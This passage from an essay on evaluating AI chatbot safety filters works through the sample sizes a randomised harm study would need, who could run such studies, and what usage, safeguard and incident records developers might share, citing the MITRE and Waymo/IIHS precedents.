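The study would need about 4.7 million users in each group for a year. The expected number of harm cases would be about 47 in the unprotected group and 24 in the protected group. Running the study would therefore mean that about 24 people in the unprotected group suffer harm that the safeguard would have prevented.

The health chatbot can't run such a study alone. If it had a million users, it would need more than nine years, and by then the company would have replaced the model and the filter many times. Commoner harms and larger effects need far fewer people:

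| Yearly risk without the safeguard | Users per group to detect a halving | Users per group to detect a fall of a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 220,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 2.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 22 million |

Displacement can therefore greatly increase the number of people a study needs. If it shrinks the reduction in total harm from a half to a quarter, the study needs almost five times as many people. If missing records mean that investigators find only half of the cases in each group, the study needs twice as many people.

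Researchers can use a much smaller sample if they study only people at higher risk. If users who mention self-harm have a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, a study of them would need about 47,000 per group instead of 4.7 million. But these are the people it would be least acceptable to leave unprotected, so comparing two reasonable filters would be more ethical than comparing a filter with nothing. The difference between two filters would probably be smaller, so the study would need more people.

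### Who could run the studies

A developer with tens of millions of users could run a randomised study by itself, but it would learn only of harm that someone had linked to its product, and it would have a stake in the result. A group like PARTS, in which several developers and large deployers supply data to an independent body for analysis, would do better. That body would also need outcome data from public agencies, such as health authorities or hotlines, just as MITRE needed police reports.

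The companies would have to share four kinds of record:

- the number of users and conversations on each deployment every month
- a dated history of each safeguard's settings, including whether it blocked or only logged
- the versions of the model and the filter
- incidents, with the deployment and time of each

Researchers could use the deployment and the time together to look up which safeguards were running when the harm occurred, as they can use a car's identification number to look up its safety features.

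Companies could provide most of this data without revealing private conversations, because researchers can measure how much people use a chatbot from totals. MITRE found that monthly or annual mileage for each vehicle was enough for some safety analyses, without records of individual trips. Monthly conversation counts could serve a similar purpose for chatbots, although researchers would still need details of the incidents.

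Publishing exposure data has already made outcome studies possible for one kind of AI system, the driverless taxi. Waymo voluntarily releases the number of miles its taxis travel. Mueller reports that IIHS researchers used these figures to compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. IIHS has urged NHTSA to require all such fleets to report their mileage every month.

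AI developers might not volunteer in the same way. A finding that a filter did little could help someone suing the company, and a company that disclosed its incidents might look more dangerous than a competitor that did not. A regulator could reduce the second problem by requiring every large provider to report the same monthly figures. Insurers could also ask for these figures, since they already collect information about firms' controls and losses.
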